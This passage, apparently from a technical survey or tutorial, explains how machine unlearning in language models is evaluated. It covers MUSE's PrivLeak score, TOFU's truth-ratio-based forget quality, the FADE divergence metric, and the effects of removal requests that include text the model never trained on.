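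One of the benchmark's two collections, News, consists of BBC articles from after August 2023. Lee and colleagues divided them at random into forget, retain and unseen sets. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected for a random split. The next table converts some of the published PrivLeak scores back into AUCs. For example, a score of 108.1% means an AUC of $0.47 \times 2.081$, or 0.98. The last column shows how well each model answers questions about the retain set, from 0 to 100.

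| Model | PrivLeak | AUC | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8% | 0.00 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.47 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 5.2% | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 108.1% | 0.98 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 24.4% | 0.58 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a penalty for changes on the retain set | −95.8% | 0.02 | 45.4 |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a gentler relative of gradient ascent. Plain gradient ascent had by far the best PrivLeak of the unlearning methods, but it left the model unable to answer a single question. This is the language-model version of the classifier that labels everything a cat. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) warns that such scores are hard to interpret when a model collapses. *DUSK* (2025), a later benchmark, adds a second score that uses the same formula to compare retained text with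 unseen text, so it can detect when a model no longer distinguishes the two.

The second collection, Books, uses the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and articles from a fan wiki as its retain set. The original model could continue passages from the novels almost word for word, yet its PrivLeak was only −57.5%. If the retrained model's AUC was 0.5, the original's was about 0.21, so in about one pair in five, an unseen text looked more like training data than a passage from the novels did. A difference between the forget set and the unseen texts could explain this.

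Results on Books have improved since 2024. *GROM* (2026) edits the model's weights in a single 0.3-minute calculation and reaches a PrivLeak of −0.22, which is close to perfect. It also reduces word-for-word overlap with the novels from 99.56 to 2.40. However, the retrained model in MUSE had an overlap of 14.3, because even a model that never trained on a passage gets some of its words right. GROM may therefore have over-forgotten the wording.

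PrivLeak corrects for a mismatched unseen set, but it requires the retrained model that the unseen set was meant to replace. Lee and colleagues could train one because they only had to repeat a short fine-tuning run on a model with 7 billion parameters. To get one for newspaper articles in the original training data, a company would have to train the whole model again. It could then compare the two models on the forgotten articles without using an unseen set.

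*Less is More* (2026) reports both PrivLeak and the plain distance of the AUC from 0.5. The plain distance needs no retrained model, but by that measure a perfectly retrained model in the newspaper example would have a leakage of 0.14.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods but chose not to use privacy scores to tune them. They considered this impractical because a developer would need both a retrained model and an unseen set from the same distribution. They also tested four membership attacks, three of which distinguished 30 models trained on certain facts from 30 that weren't, with an AUC of 0.92 or 0.93. But after they rounded the unlearned models' weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, the attacks often found more traces of the forgotten facts. On a scale where 1 means no increase, the four attacks scored between 0.48 and 0.61.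 Rounding can't add information about those facts, so some of the models that had passed before rounding must still have contained it.

### Forget quality in TOFU

TOFU, another benchmark from 2024, avoids held-out text. It consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each, so a model can learn about them only through fine-tuning. Its main score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set. Both models get the same forgotten questions, so differences in date or topic can't affect the comparison.

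The comparison uses a "truth ratio". For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a paraphrase of the correct answer and $A$ a set of wrong answers in the same style. Writing $|a|$ for the number of tokens in an answer,

$$R(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} \Pr(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\Pr(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents stop long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. If a model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.3 per token and the right one 0.9, the ratio is 0.33. If it gives them all about the same probability, the ratio is near 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' distributions of ratios over all the forgotten questions. Forget quality is the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best score and large negative numbers are bad.

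This score has some of the usual weaknesses of comparing whole sets. Errors on different questions can cancel out, and the same difference between two models gives a worse score when there are more questions.

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* that the score also depends on the wording of the reference answers. They used gradient ascent to remove 40 questions, 1% of TOFU, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still gave some of the original answers word for word, for example that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. Replacing the paraphrased reference answers with the original answers lowered the score to −31.05.

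The gap is real, but −5.03 is still a failing score. The paper describes these figures as base-10 logarithms, but a test on 40 questions per model can't produce a p-value below about $10^{-23}$, so they are probably natural logarithms. Even then, −5.03 means a p-value of about 0.007, which is strong evidence that the unlearned model differs from the retrained one. Someone who saw only the improvement in scores would have thought the unlearning was mostly complete.

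### FADE

Cho and colleagues propose a score without reference answers, called FADE (functional alignment for distributional equivalence). Both models write their own answers to each forgotten question, and each then assigns a probability to the other's answers. With $p_r$ for the retrained model's probabilities and $p_u$ for the unlearned model's,

$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\!\left[\log \frac{p_r(x \mid q)}{p_u(x \mid q)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\!\left[\log \frac{p_u(x \mid q)}{p_r(x \mid q)}\right].$$

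FADE adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions between the retrained and unlearned models' answers. Suppose the retrained model answers "photographer" or "dermatologist" with equal probability, while the unlearned model answers "photographer" 90% of the time and "dermatologist" 10%. The two divergences are 0.51 and 0.37, so FADE is 0.88. Cho and colleagues estimate each divergence from 100 sampled answers per question. Because retraining with a different random seed changes the answers, they also calculate FADE between pairs of retrained models and use the results as the target.

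None of the five unlearning methods tested came close to this level on TOFU. One question asks for the profession of an invented author's father. For three retrained models, "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" was a likely answer, with losses between 0.9 and 1.9. After unlearning, the loss on that answer was between 20.6 and 2,112. Gradient ascent produced the model with the highest loss, which just repeated the word "narratives".

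The results were similar for image generators. Before unlearning, a model's FADE for pictures in the style of Monet was 84. One method raised it to 335, although a classifier recognised Monet's style in only 1% of the resulting pictures. Two retrained models differed by 0.27.

A high FADE shows that a model behaves differently from a retrained one, but not that it still contains the forgotten information. Gradient ascent moved the language model further from the retrained model than it had been before unlearning, because it made the model produce gibberish, which is even less like a retrained model's guesses than the correct answers are. A model that refuses to answer also has a high FADE. An evaluator therefore needs a second test to check whether the information remains. FADE also covers only the questions the evaluator asks, so a model could match the retrained one on these and still reveal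 the facts when a question is phrased differently. Like PrivLeak and forget quality, FADE requires a retrained model.

### Requests to forget text the model never saw

So far, the forgotten text has always been in the training data. In practice, people who ask for removal usually can't see what a model was trained on, so their requests may include things it never encountered. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such requests in *Confess What You Know*. They took 20 of TOFU's invented authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. They trained the model on the first two groups but not the third. One removal request covered only the first group, and another covered the first and third. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

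| Questions | Before | First request | With never-seen questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on and requested | 0.995 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Trained on but not requested | 0.996 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| About other authors (retain set) | 0.995 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Adding the never-seen questions barely improved forgetting but damaged performance on the retain set much more. The damage was smaller in the model's written answers, whose overlap with the correct answers about other authors was 0.64 after the first request and 0.61 after the second. After the first request, the model lost unlisted facts about the targeted authors at about the same rate as facts about unrelated authors, so the forgetting did not generalise.

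Kim and colleagues explain the extra damage with gradients. Let $g_S$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_{\text{retain}}$ the gradient on the retain set. One step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the retain set by about

$$\eta\,\langle g_S, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle = \eta\left(\tfrac12 \langle g_{\text{trained}}, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle + \tfrac12 \langle g_{\text{never seen}}, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle\right)$$

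when half of the forget set was never in training. The researchers measured both terms during unlearning and found that the second was much larger. Their interpretation is that gradients on memorised facts point to something specific, while gradients on never-seen facts have nothing specific to remove and affect general abilities instead. It probably also matters that a memorised answer starts with a probability near 1, where the loss is almost flat, while a never-seen answer starts on a steep part of the curve.

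Text the model never trained on already meets the unseen-data criterion, so unlearning it should leave the model unchanged. Gradient ascent changes the model anyway, because it raises the loss on any text it is given. A method that raised the loss on each text only to the level of similar unseen texts, as measured by relative exposure for instance, would barely change the model.

A developer with complete training records can search them and drop from the forget set any text that isn't there. Without records, running a membership attack on each text helps little, since such attacks do hardly better than chance on the data used to train large language models, according to Kim and colleagues. Their method, CONFS, prompts the model for information about a person, breaks the answers into single facts, prompts it with follow-up questions, and discards facts that it doesn't repeat consistently.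 On TOFU, 54% of the resulting forget set was still never-seen material, compared with 68% and 91% for two other methods that have a model write its own forget set. One step of gradient ascent on these three sets raised the loss on the retain set by 0.11, 0.31 and 3.53, respectively, although the sets also differed in other ways.

Never-seen text in a request also makes unlearning look more successful on membership tests than it is. Suppose an attack separates memorised texts perfectly from comparable unseen ones, with an AUC of 1, but does no better than guessing on never-seen texts. If half of the request is memorised and half was never in training, the AUC for the whole request is only 0.75, even before the developer removes anything. Testing only the texts that training records confirm were used would avoid this.
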